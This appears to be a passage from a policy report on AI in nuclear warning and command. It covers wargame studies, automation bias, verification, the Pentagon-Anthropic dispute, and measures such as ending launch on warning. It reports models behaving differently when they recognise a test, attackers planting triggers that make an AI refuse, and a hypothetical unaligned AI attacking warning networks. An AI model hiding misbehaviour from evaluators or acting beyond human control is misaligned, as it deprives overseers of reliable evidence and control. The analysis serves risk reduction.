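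The answers were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same question agreed in only 43 per cent of the escalation cases. In 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. A president who received one of those answers would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice. The most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, also recommended nuclear use most often, so consistency does not make a model safe. Averaged over the models, nuclear options made up 31 per cent of the advice to North Korea and 10 per cent of the advice to the United States, though some of that gap may reflect real differences in strategy.

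Payne's 95 per cent is a share of games, while Jensen's 2 per cent is a share of individual choices, so the two figures do not contradict each other. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, in which the two players made about 31 choices between them. If each choice carried a 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, the highest rate in Jensen's study, about 45 per cent of games would include it. Much of the remaining difference comes from Payne's game itself, which rewarded winning. Each side also reacted to the other's escalation, and accidents made actions more escalatory at some point in 86 per cent of games.

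Neither study compared the models with people facing the same choices, so neither shows that a model would be more reckless than a human leader. Jensen and colleagues gave the models a fixed list of answers that left out options a real adviser might suggest. When they added "none of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, the models chose it 19 per cent of the time.

Role-play is better at revealing faults than at ruling them out. If a model changes its advice when someone repeats the question, that fault matters in any job, but a model that responds calmly in a game might still behave differently with a real deadline. These studies also tested models on advising what a leader should do, a job that hardly anyone wants to give to AI, whereas a warning AI would have to judge whether an attack was happening. None of the four studies measured how often a model reached the right answer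 when given conflicting satellite and radar data.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Even a well-tested AI could make a warning centre less safe if the crew used it badly. The 2003 Patriot shootings of friendly aircraft are a standard example of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. People can also trust machines too little. In July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer had correctly recorded the plane as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

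Suppose an AI is wrong in 1 per cent of cases. A crew that catches 90 per cent of its errors, and never overrules it when it is right, will be wrong in 0.1 per cent of cases. If automation bias leads the crew to catch only 20 per cent of the errors, it will be wrong in 0.8 per cent of cases. But a suspicious crew that catches 90 per cent of the errors and also overrules one correct report in ten will be wrong in 10 per cent of cases. These numbers are invented, but they show why crews need some way to judge when the AI is likely to be wrong, as well as an instruction to be sceptical.

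In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for both mistakes. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some received advice from an AI and others from a human analyst, and the researchers measured how often they changed their answers. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. People who knew a little about AI were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most.

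The participants were members of the public and nothing depended on their answers, so the results may not apply to trained crews. If they do, a short introductory course could make officers worse at using an AI by giving them confidence in it before they understand how it fails.

A more reliable AI also gives its users less practice in catching mistakes. Suppose a crew member sees 13 launches a shift, in the middle of the range that Hayes cites for a quiet shift at Buckley, and works 200 shifts a year. An AI that misjudged one launch in 10,000 would make a mistake during that person's shifts about once every four years. Airports address a similar problem by inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert. A warning centre would have to do this on a separate simulator, because test data in the live system caused the false alarm of November 1979.

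For these reasons, specialists at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting wanted testers to evaluate people and AI together. The simplest measure would be how often a crew reaches the right conclusion with and without the AI, including when the AI is wrong. The crews would know that no missiles were coming, and they could get tired, so the test could never run to millions of trials. A few thousand might be possible. If nobody made a mistake, that would be enough to show an error rate below about one in 1,000.

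### Partial remedies

Formal proof avoids the need for millions of trials. Engineers write down precisely what a program must do and prove mathematically that it does so for every possible input. They have done this for seL4, an operating system core of about 9,000 lines of code. In a US military research programme, hackers who already controlled one part of an unmanned helicopter's software could not break through seL4 to the rest.

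Proof works much less well for AI itself. *Reluplex* (Katz and colleagues, 2017) proved that networks built to help aircraft avoid collisions follow certain safety rules, but each network had only 300 artificial neurons, while large language models have billions of adjustable numbers. Proof also requires an exact definition of what the program must detect, and nobody can write one for "a real attack". Proof is more useful for the ordinary software around an AI. For example, engineers might prove that the AI's output can reach only an advisory screen. That would limit the harm from bad advice, though the advice could still be wrong.

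Interpretability research studies an AI's internal calculations to work out what it is doing, so it might reveal a hidden aim that tests miss. When Anthropic examined Claude Sonnet 4.5, it found internal patterns linked to recognising a test. Suppressing some of them made the model misbehave somewhat more often. The experiment was real progress because it measured an effect of test awareness that the model's written answers did not reveal. But finding these patterns doesn't show that there are no others.

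Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare these methods with the instruments inspectors used under nuclear treaties. The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles looked identical from outside, but only the SS-20 was banned. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, a test that experts on both sides could check. Fujimoto and Benz judge that interpretability does not yet provide evidence that all AI experts would accept as conclusive.

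Comparing the answers of several AI models would allow the warhead designers' method of multiplying small probabilities only if the models' errors were independent. If three models were each wrong 1 per cent of the time, independently, a majority would be wrong in about three cases in 10,000. Three copies of one model would share its systematic faults, so a majority of them could be wrong as often as a single copy. If only a tenth of each model's errors were common to all three and the rest were independent, a majority would be wrong in about 12 cases in 10,000, four times as often as with full independence.

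Different designers tend to make the same mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote software to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Across a million tests, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency in AI. In one set of results, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. A second model is still worth having, but a check that works on a different principle, such as a fixed rule about how fast a missile can move, would probably add more.

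The most practical remedy for now is to give AI narrow jobs in which people can find and correct its mistakes before they matter. The Federation's list of suitable jobs includes maintenance and searching for software flaws. Each time an engineer checks a flaw the AI has reported, the result adds a real trial to the evidence about its reliability. Within a few years, an AI could build up thousands of checked results in such work.

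That record would be weak evidence of how the AI would perform in a crisis, but it might still lead commanders to trust the AI in one. The Federation calls this danger "function creep" and recommends a new review, new tests and fresh authorisation before any move from a supporting job to a more sensitive one. A tool that compared sensor readings to find faulty equipment could easily become one that advised crews on whether an attack was real, and its mistakes would then be far more dangerous, even if the software had hardly changed.

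## Would armed forces, and their rivals, accept AI near nuclear command?

Armed forces already use AI in supporting roles around nuclear command, and the United States, Britain, France and China have promised that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. It is less clear whether commanders would rely on AI for warning and advice, or how a rival would react if they did.

### What nuclear forces use or plan to use

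STRATCOM openly wants AI. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, said in 2024 that AI would improve nuclear decision-making but must never make the decisions. Officials have said much less about which tools they have installed. In June 2026 Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, specialists in military AI, told War on the Rocks that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some work continued, for example on protecting nuclear networks from hackers, but the department was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

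Interest in using AI for warning is growing. Agahi reports that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that adapts commercial technology, has announced plans for software that would combine data from satellites, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. NTI warned in September 2026 that AI was already entering nuclear systems before anyone had built the safety and security frameworks to manage it.

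Claims that go further rest mostly on inference. The New Republic drew on contracts and officers' statements to argue that AI is spreading into "left of launch" operations against missiles still on the ground. One was a $200 million US Air Force contract with Rhombus Power for an AI platform for strategic decisions. Rhombus's software made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, and about 25,000 were accurate, so it was wrong roughly 19 times a day. This evidence does not prove that the Air Force uses the software to plan strikes on nuclear missiles. More reassuringly, the company says it helped to calm a clash between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not preparation for nuclear use.

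Russia's best-known automated system, Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, went on duty in the Soviet Union in 1985. Former Soviet officers have said that leaders would switch it on in a crisis, and its sensors would then check for the flash, shock and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If the sensors detected explosions and the links to the high command had failed, a small crew in a deep bunker could fire rockets that broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Accounts differ on whether the system could also work without the crew.

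Fake missile tracks alone would not set Perimeter off. A deceiver would also have to fake the explosions and cut the links to Moscow while the system was switched on. Perimeter may even make a false warning less dangerous, because leaders who are sure Russia would retaliate even if they were killed have less reason to launch before the warheads land. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty, and there is no public evidence that it uses machine learning. Perimeter also serves as a threat. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, reminded Donald Trump of the Dead Hand during an online quarrel, and Trump announced the next day that he was moving two nuclear submarines.

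Less is known about China. Kitsch Liao, of the Atlantic Council think tank, said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI as experts* that the Chinese army has sought to use AI to act faster than its adversaries. He was talking about military decisions in general, so applying his remark to nuclear warning would be a guess, though Chinese experts have shown interest in using AI to judge alarms.

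### What governments have promised

The promises differ in how much of the process they cover.

| Promise | Who made it | What people must control | Does it cover warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear policy statements, 2022 | United States, Britain, France | All actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes |
| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | United States, China | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
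| UN resolution, December 2025 | 118 states, none with nuclear weapons | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Not by name |
| Trump-Xi understanding, November 2026 | United States, China | The launch of any "major military operation" | No |

Suppose an AI system gave a warning crew a false alert of 200 incoming missiles, and a president believed the crew and ordered retaliation. Both governments would still have kept the Biden-Xi promise, because a person made the decision.

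Even the broader promises of 2022 do not define human involvement, so an officer who glances at a screen and approves its conclusion within five seconds counts as involved. Paul Dean, who runs NTI's nuclear programme, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (2026) that the important question is how far AI will affect the human decision. In the same article, a senior defence official said it remained Pentagon policy to keep a human in the loop "on all decisions on whether to employ nuclear weapons". That wording omits "informing". The omission may only be shorthand for the same policy, but someone could cite it to justify automating more of the warning process.

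US law does not fill the gap. Congress's policy on AI and nuclear safeguards, declared in the defence act for 2025, covers weapons and orders rather than warnings. A 2023 bill to ban spending on any AI that could launch nuclear weapons by itself did not pass. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills on human accountability and judgement in military AI, but Congress had passed neither by late November (Frudd, 2026, in *Bessent*).

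The UN vote showed how little the nuclear powers want others to set rules for them. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence into command, control and* (2025) demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems and urged nuclear states to publish policies on how they would ensure it. The vote was 118 in favour and nine against, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Britain and France voted against, although they had already endorsed the principle of human control. Russia, Israel and North Korea also voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

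According to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, the three Western powers objected that the resolution left out the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command. Russia thought the nuclear states should discuss the matter among themselves first. Pakistan complained that the resolution did not account for differences in how nuclear states run their systems and how much they disclose. The Western objection has some merit, because the three powers could have had in mind a defensive AI that exposes a spoofed attack, and a rule strict enough to exclude every AI from warning would exclude that one too. But the resolution did not ban AI and is not legally binding, so the three Western powers would have given up little by voting for it.

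A year later, on 4 December 2026, the 75 members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons went further and warned about AI in "early warning systems" as well as in command, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026) reported. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended.

The newest promise is also the vaguest. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced it on television the day after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. He said both leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, which the administration calls "super intelligence" or SI (Reuters, via AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). According to VOA, neither government put this in a written statement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*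 (2026) notes that China's state news agency described the exchange more generally, saying Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

Scharre and Depp called the 2024 statement a valuable first step but said much work remained. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise argues that governments need to turn the principle into operational safeguards. The most useful safeguard against a false warning would be a promise that crews will always see the original sensor data as well as the software's conclusion.

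### What officers think of AI

Surveys suggest that officers are wary of AI but willing to use it under the right conditions. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and scholar, surveyed officers at the Army and Naval war colleges about AI in weapons. The officers trusted it more when its purpose was not lethal, when it was precise and when a human supervised it. In a separate survey of the American public, published in 2023, Sarah Kreps, Lushenko and colleagues found a "trust paradox", in which people often supported uses of AI that they did not trust.

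In an older study of drones, Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed American troops who direct air strikes from the ground. These troops generally preferred aircraft with a pilot on board, especially when soldiers on their own side were under fire. If warning crews think the same way, they will be least willing to rely on an AI during a real alarm, when it could help most.

None of these surveys was about nuclear warning crews, whose work is more secret and more strictly scripted. People also don't always do what they tell researchers they would do. The analyst whose chatbot report nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship in spring 2026 used AI twice without checking it properly. About 3 million military and civilian staff use GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, according to company figures in The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*. An officer who would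 reject an AI judgement about incoming missiles may still read an intelligence summary that a chatbot wrote.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 a dispute became public between the Pentagon and Anthropic over how far an AI supplier could limit military use of its product. Anthropic had been the first major AI company to agree to work on the US military's classified networks, in late 2024. It did not allow the Pentagon to use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it had no interest in either use, but wanted permission for "all lawful purposes".

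The Pentagon and Anthropic disagree about a conversation on missile attack. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that in early December 2025 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Anthropic's AI could stop them. People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. A defence official gave the Washington Post a similar account, but described an intercontinental missile and a meeting in January.

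Anthropic called the story "patently false" and said every version of the contract it had proposed would have allowed missile defence. No recording or transcript is public, and the government's version comes from unnamed officials, so outsiders can't determine what Amodei said. Albergotti also reports that Amodei told Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in February that the Pentagon could use Claude to automate missile defence.

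Hegseth's department gave Anthropic until 5.01 p.m. on 27 February to accept its terms. Officials threatened to force the company to comply under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. They also threatened to label it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work. Amodei refused, arguing that today's AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that surveillance law has not caught up with what AI can do. Trump then ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology.

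Michael later explained his reasoning on a podcast. According to Fine Day Radio, he described a hypothetical Chinese hypersonic attack that left the United States 90 seconds to respond, and argued that a human operator might not be able to tell the targets apart by eye. He had in mind Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile-defence system. The Republic reported that he also said he needed "a reliable, steady partner".

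His argument is much stronger for interceptors than for nuclear retaliation. If an AI fires an interceptor at a false track, it usually just wastes an expensive missile, but if it persuades a president to retaliate, it may start a war. Interceptors are rockets, though, and a large salvo fired at missiles that do not exist could alarm another country's warning crews. Someone staging a false attack might therefore find an automated missile defence easier to deceive than a president, and use its reaction to frighten the other side.

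The dispute shows that the Pentagon objects strongly to a supplier deciding how it may use AI in an emergency, though neither side proposed letting Claude control nuclear weapons. The Pentagon had also come to depend on Anthropic. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment' when defense leaders realized how*, describes the moment when defence leaders realised how indispensable the company had become and what losing access would mean.

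### Would an armed force accept an AI that might refuse?

Anthropic's limits were both in its contract and in safeguards built into the models, according to Fortune (2026). The company could not block a particular use on an isolated network, but a model trained to refuse certain requests would still refuse them.

Nuclear forces would not welcome an AI in the launch chain that might hesitate over an order, since they have not tolerated much doubt even from people. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to be an American missile launch officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but weapons are also required to work whenever the president orders their use, and a crew member who might hesitate over a valid order makes that less certain.

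Commanders could accept an AI's refusals more easily in other jobs. If an AI refused to search a piece of code for flaws, engineers would use another tool and lose a few hours. A refusal to assess an alarm would be more serious. At the 1979–80 rate of roughly 98 possible threats a year, an adviser that refused 1 per cent of legitimate requests would refuse to assess about one threat a year. An attacker who learned what made the AI refuse could also try to plant that trigger in the data, so that the AI refused when the crew needed it.

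An AI that never refused an order would have the opposite weakness, because it would obey anyone who took over an authorised account. If an intruder told it to stop reporting tampering, a good defensive AI should refuse. The armed forces therefore want an AI that obeys real commanders and resists impostors, but it can be hard to tell commanders from impostors during a crisis. The armed forces may also disagree with the developer about who should set the AI's limits, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

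A practical compromise would be to agree the exceptions in advance and test them. Anthropic says it offered this for missile defence. For a warning adviser, the contract could list the few things it must refuse, such as deleting its records or hiding a sensor that contradicts an alarm. Crews would also have to practise working without the adviser, so that a refusal could never stop them assessing an attack.

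### What a rival would see

An AI that protects one country's nuclear command could frighten another country. Software that combines radar, satellite images and intelligence to check for a false alarm can also help find missile launchers. Secure communications help a government coordinate a first strike as well as retaliate. And an AI that traced intruders through foreign networks would look like an intruder to the people defending those networks.

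According to The New Republic, retired Lieutenant General John Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, has described constant AI surveillance of another state's nuclear forces as especially destabilising. A state that fears losing its missiles may put them on higher alert or shorten its own checks. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists made a similar point about the Trump administration's first missile-defence review, which counted strikes on enemy launchers as part of defence. She expected Russia and China to reject the American view that the new technology was defensive.

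A rival should be more alarmed by an AI if an attacker would want it more than a defender would. Suppose Russian officials think there is a 10 per cent chance that the United States is preparing a first strike, and then learn that it has installed a new AI.

| How likely the US is to install the AI | Russia's new estimate of a planned first strike |
|---|---|
| Twice as likely if it is planning a strike | 18% |
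| Equally likely either way | 10% |
| Half as likely if it is planning a strike | 5% |

A tool that tracks mobile missiles belongs in the top row. A tool that searches a country's own software for flaws is closer to the middle, because any sensible government would want it. An AI that delayed retaliation until another officer had checked the warning might belong in the bottom row, since a government planning to strike first would have less use for it. The calculation assumes that Russian officials know what the AI does, and they probably would not.

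AI is much harder to inspect than missiles were. Satellites can count silos and submarines, but they can't show whether software checks alarms or chooses targets. A state that showed a rival its code would also reveal the code's flaws. Even if inspectors approved a program, engineers could replace it the next day. A promise to keep a human in the loop is just as hard to verify, because a setting might determine whether the program needs human approval.

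Governments therefore have to rely on political statements for more assurance than such statements can easily provide. At their meeting in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date for it and made no arms-control commitments, according to Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. When Bessent announced the understanding on human involvement, he also called Chinese AI models dangerous and said the United States must stay ahead. He saw no contradiction between these messages, and there need not be one, but Chinese officials who hear both have little reason to assume that a new American AI is only for defence.

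### Competition and caution

The armed forces as a whole are under strong pressure to move quickly. In January 2026 Hegseth told them to adopt AI as though the country were at war, and in September he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. According to Frudd, Trump told reporters in November that "whoever wins SI wins". Michael defended giving machines more autonomy partly by arguing that China could do the same.

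Competition between suppliers also weakens limits on military use of AI. By late February 2026, officials said, other leading AI companies had accepted the "all lawful purposes" terms for unclassified work, and xAI had also accepted them for classified systems. A company that insists on stricter limits because of concerns about reliability can be replaced by one that does not, even if those concerns are correct.

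Nuclear forces have their own reasons to adopt AI slowly, including strict certification and the lack of proof that an advanced AI is reliable enough. A country with submarines that can survive an attack also gains little by being first to automate its warnings, because the submarines can still retaliate after an attack even if a rival's AI assesses alarms two minutes faster.

Countries such as Russia, which has few working warning satellites, and Pakistan, which has very little warning time, might gain more from a fast AI but might have less money to test it. They might also fear that a rival's AI had found their missiles, which would give them another reason to hurry.

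Officials are most cautious about systems they call nuclear, and much less cautious about the ordinary intelligence that feeds them. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic Over* reports that the Pentagon is developing procedures that allow different levels of autonomy depending on the risk. A launch system would surely be in the strictest category. A chatbot that summarises reports about a foreign army probably would not be, although its summary could reach the officers who brief a president.

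AI is therefore more likely to enter nuclear decision-making gradually, through analysts' tools and sensor software, than through a decision to let a machine judge whether an attack is real. Liao expects deadly AI mistakes to continue "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider", VOA reports. He wants governments to work out beforehand how such errors could start or widen a war, and says there are still too few concrete scenarios.

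## What lowers the danger without relying on a trusted AI?

Governments can make a false warning less dangerous without deciding whether any AI is trustworthy. Most of the available measures date from the Cold War, and the most helpful ones would give leaders more time.

### Ending launch on warning

A president could end launch on warning by ordering STRATCOM to take the option out of its war plans and exercises. Crews would still report missiles, bombers could still take off and leaders could still move to safety, but nobody would retaliate until warheads had exploded.

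A faked attack would then fail, because no warheads would land. American navigation satellites carry sensors that detect nuclear explosions, and the organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban has planned 337 stations and laboratories in 89 countries. An attacker who had made 200 missiles appear on American screens would also have to fake explosions on these instruments and block phone calls to the cities that had supposedly been destroyed.

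Extra time helps against break-ins, insiders and deception. Engineers can compare the screens with the original sensor data. After a corrupt officer's shift ends, honest colleagues can look at the same evidence. A foreign leader shown declaring war in a faked video can release a real one in reply. Suppose each hour of checking has a 20 per cent chance of exposing a false warning. The chance that the warning goes unexposed would be about 97 per cent after the seven minutes that Blair allowed a president, but only 0.5 per cent after a full day. Real checks would not work at such a steady rate, and a day of crisis also gives both armies time to do things that really are alarming.

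The main objection is that the attack may be real. The United States could lose about 400 missiles in their silos, and a strike on Washington could kill the president and many of those in the line of succession. Blair argued in the 1980s that the command network was even more vulnerable than the weapons it controlled.

Submarines are a good answer to the first part of this objection, because they mean the president would lose little by waiting. If eight of the 14 American missile submarines were at sea, each carrying 20 missiles with four warheads per missile, 640 warheads would survive the loss of every silo and bomber base.

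Submarines are a weaker answer to the second part because they still need an order. In Britain, which relies on submarines alone for its nuclear weapons, each prime minister writes sealed letters telling the submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, one way for a commander to check whether this has happened is to listen for BBC Radio 4. A deceiver could try to cut off a submarine's communications and convince its commander that Britain had been destroyed, but the commander would have far longer to look for other evidence than a president has during a missile warning.

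The submarine argument works for the United States, Britain and France. Russia usually has fewer submarines at sea, though it also has mobile missiles on land. Pakistan has no ballistic-missile submarines.

In the United States, resistance to ending launch on warning comes mainly from nuclear commanders and from senators whose states host the missile fields. They fear that an enemy would be more willing to attack the silos if it knew the missiles would stay in them. But supporters of the silos value them because an enemy would have to use hundreds of warheads to destroy them, and that would still be true if the president waited to launch. Rivals could not verify that the war plans had changed, but that matters less than it would for a treaty, because a country that stops launching on warning is harder to trick even if nobody else believes it has stopped.

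### Lowering alert levels

A frightened president could ignore a policy of waiting, but lowering alert levels makes a quick launch physically impossible. A country can store warheads apart from its missiles, or disable the missiles so that technicians must visit each silo to restore them. Either step would delay a launch even if an intruder forged a perfect order, insiders sent a genuine one without authority, or a deepfake persuaded a leader to strike first.

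Governments have lowered the alert level of their nuclear weapons before. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American bombers and 450 older missiles off alert, and Mikhail Gorbachev responded within days by doing the same with about 500 Soviet missiles. Both acted without waiting for a treaty. Since 1998 Britain has kept its patrolling submarine at several days' notice to fire.

The danger of taking missiles off alert is that a country may later put them back on. If it did so because of a false warning, the other country's satellites would detect real preparations, and that country might hurry to do the same. Whichever finished first might be tempted to attack. Missile forces use this argument against lower alert levels, and it is a good one for a country whose weapons are all on land. Submarines that stay hidden at sea reduce the danger, because a country that has them does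 not need to finish first.

Storing warheads separately from missiles also means guarding them in more places and moving them by road. Inspectors would find it hard to confirm that a submarine at sea could not fire quickly. China long kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles but is now moving away from that practice.

### Forces that can survive an attack

Hidden submarines, mobile missiles and spare command posts make it safer for leaders to wait while others stop a hacker or expose a forged video. They are expensive. The United States expects to pay well over $100 billion for the 12 submarines that will replace its current fleet.

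One country's survivable weapons can also shorten another's warning time. An American missile submarine near the Russian coast allows an American president to wait but leaves a Russian president only minutes to decide. Keeping submarines far from a rival's shores would help, and modern missiles have the range to make that possible. Navies dislike such limits because they narrow the area an enemy has to search, and compliance would be hard to check without revealing where the submarines were.

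For India and Pakistan, putting nuclear weapons on patrolling submarines makes it possible to wait before responding to a warning, but it removes a physical barrier against unauthorised use, because the warheads have to be with their missiles.

### Different equipment and better codes

Engineers can keep one fault or intruder from corrupting both satellite and radar warnings by giving the two systems separate computers, software from different suppliers and separate communication lines. They can also show crews both reports before any program combines them. An attacker would then have to break in several times, and an insider in one data centre could do less damage. Separate equipment offers little protection against a faked speech that makes everyone expect an attack.

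Using separate systems means buying, maintaining and staffing several where one might do. Separate suppliers also make some of the same mistakes, as 27 programmers did in the 1986 experiment. The Pentagon's wider plans favour connecting systems. Fujimoto and Benz point out that integrating nuclear command is one of five lines of effort in its strategy for linking sensors and commanders across the armed forces. A shared network can help the right officer see a warning sooner, but it can also let a single flaw spread to more systems.

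Authentication, or proving who sent a message, could also become stronger. Secret keys could protect more of the sensor data, and officers could exchange agreed codes during telephone calls, so that a cloned voice would not be enough to impersonate one of them. These checks would still fail against an intruder inside a sensor's computer or an insider who sold the keys, as John Walker did.

Armed forces have sometimes resisted stronger codes for fear of blocking a real order. Blair claimed that Strategic Air Command set the unlocking codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977 so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied it. The fear of blocking a real order is a weaker objection to codes that authenticate warning data, since crews can treat a report that fails the check as unconfirmed and look at another sensor.

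### Independent fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent inspection of how a country's nuclear systems might lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former American ambassador to the UN, led one for the Pentagon that finished in 1992. Reviewers can look across organisations, so they are well placed to find a computer, supplier or password that several safeguards depend on. By the earlier calculation for layered safeguards, removing one shared flaw can lower the danger more than strengthening any single safeguard.

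Isabelle Williams of NTI wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out new reviews that cover AI, including its use in intelligence analysis and cyber operations. She points out that people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear officials do not understand advanced AI. A useful review would therefore need both kinds of expert, but few people have the clearance and knowledge to take part.

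The review would cost very little compared with modernising NC3, though repairs could cost much more than the review. Military organisations may resist outsiders who could embarrass them. They also have a good reason for secrecy, because a list of the system's weaknesses would help an attacker. Reviewers could keep the findings on paper and publish only which problems the government had accepted and when it would fix them.

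A review mostly helps against break-ins and insiders. It could also cover deception if reviewers staged realistic drills with false news and conflicting sensor readings. Its findings would go out of date, since engineers change software every year and a review might happen only once a decade.

### Promises not to interfere

States could promise not to attack, disable or plant software in each other's NC3. They have made related promises before. The 1971 agreement on unexplained nuclear incidents, which has no end date, requires Washington and Moscow to tell each other about signs of interference with their missile-warning systems if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, prohibited interference with the satellites used to check compliance, which probably included some early-warning satellites. That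 treaty expired in February 2026, as Fujimoto and Benz note.

Intelligence agencies would resist a new promise because they want to know what a rival's nuclear forces are doing. Military planners would lose the option of disabling missiles before launch. Violations would also be hard to prove, and the same hidden program might serve for spying or sabotage.

An unaligned AI would not be a party to the agreement and would lose nothing if it collapsed. Many states keep their promises because the other side would otherwise retaliate in kind, but that threat gives an unaligned AI no reason to hold back. Even the states may not feel bound by vague commitments. Renshaw and Hunnicutt report that after the Shenzhen declaration, Putin said nobody would be forced to comply.

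States could still make an AI's attack harder by promising to limit the hidden programs they plant in each other's networks, which an AI might steal or take over to gain access. The promise could also require each government to investigate attacks that AI systems launch from its territory.

The promise would also help officials judge who was responsible for an intrusion. Suppose a rival is behind 90 of every 100 intrusions found in a warning network, and third parties are behind the other ten. If the promise made the rival cut its intrusions by nine-tenths, only nine of the remaining 19 would be the rival's, so the chance that it was behind a newly discovered intrusion would fall from 90 per cent to about 47 per cent. But officials would have to believe that the rival was mostly keeping its word. Otherwise, they might treat the intrusion as a broken promise and fear an attack.

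### Talking to the other side

The Moscow-Washington hotline carries text, which leaves less room for mistranslation than a telephone call and does not depend on recognising a voice. It proved useful during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, when President Lyndon Johnson told Soviet leaders that American carrier aircraft were flying to help a damaged US ship, not to join the fighting. India and Pakistan have a hotline between senior military officers. Hotlines only help if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

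During a missile warning, a denial from the other country has little value by itself, because leaders who had launched a surprise attack might also deny it. Evidence that an attacker could not easily supply, such as live data from the other country's warning sensors, would be more convincing. Around New Year 2000, Russian and American officers watched shared warning data together in Colorado Springs, because both governments feared that the date change might cause computer faults. The two countries agreed that year to build a permanent joint centre in Moscow, but it never opened.

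The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, has proposed CATALINK, a system that would let leaders of several nuclear states exchange short messages on simple devices, over routes that would keep working if the internet failed. The design would be open to inspection, so no government would have to trust a rival's secret hardware. The institute still listed the project in September 2026, when *IST at STRATCOM* (Cortino, 2026) described its team's visit to a STRATCOM symposium. No nuclear-armed state is publicly known to have adopted CATALINK. Governments might hesitate to give leaders a device that other governments had helped to design, and they would have to test it constantly for anyone to rely on it in a crisis.

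At their September 2026 summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to create a narrower channel, a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to both governments' statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The military line may matter more during a missile warning, because the first officers to see the alarm will not know whether AI is involved.

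In November, Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the incident channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. On 17 November, EconoTimes noted in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The Taiwanese news outlet UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the governments had set the next round of talks for 27 November and were preparing it through their trade negotiations. Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng, both economic officials, had led the first round.

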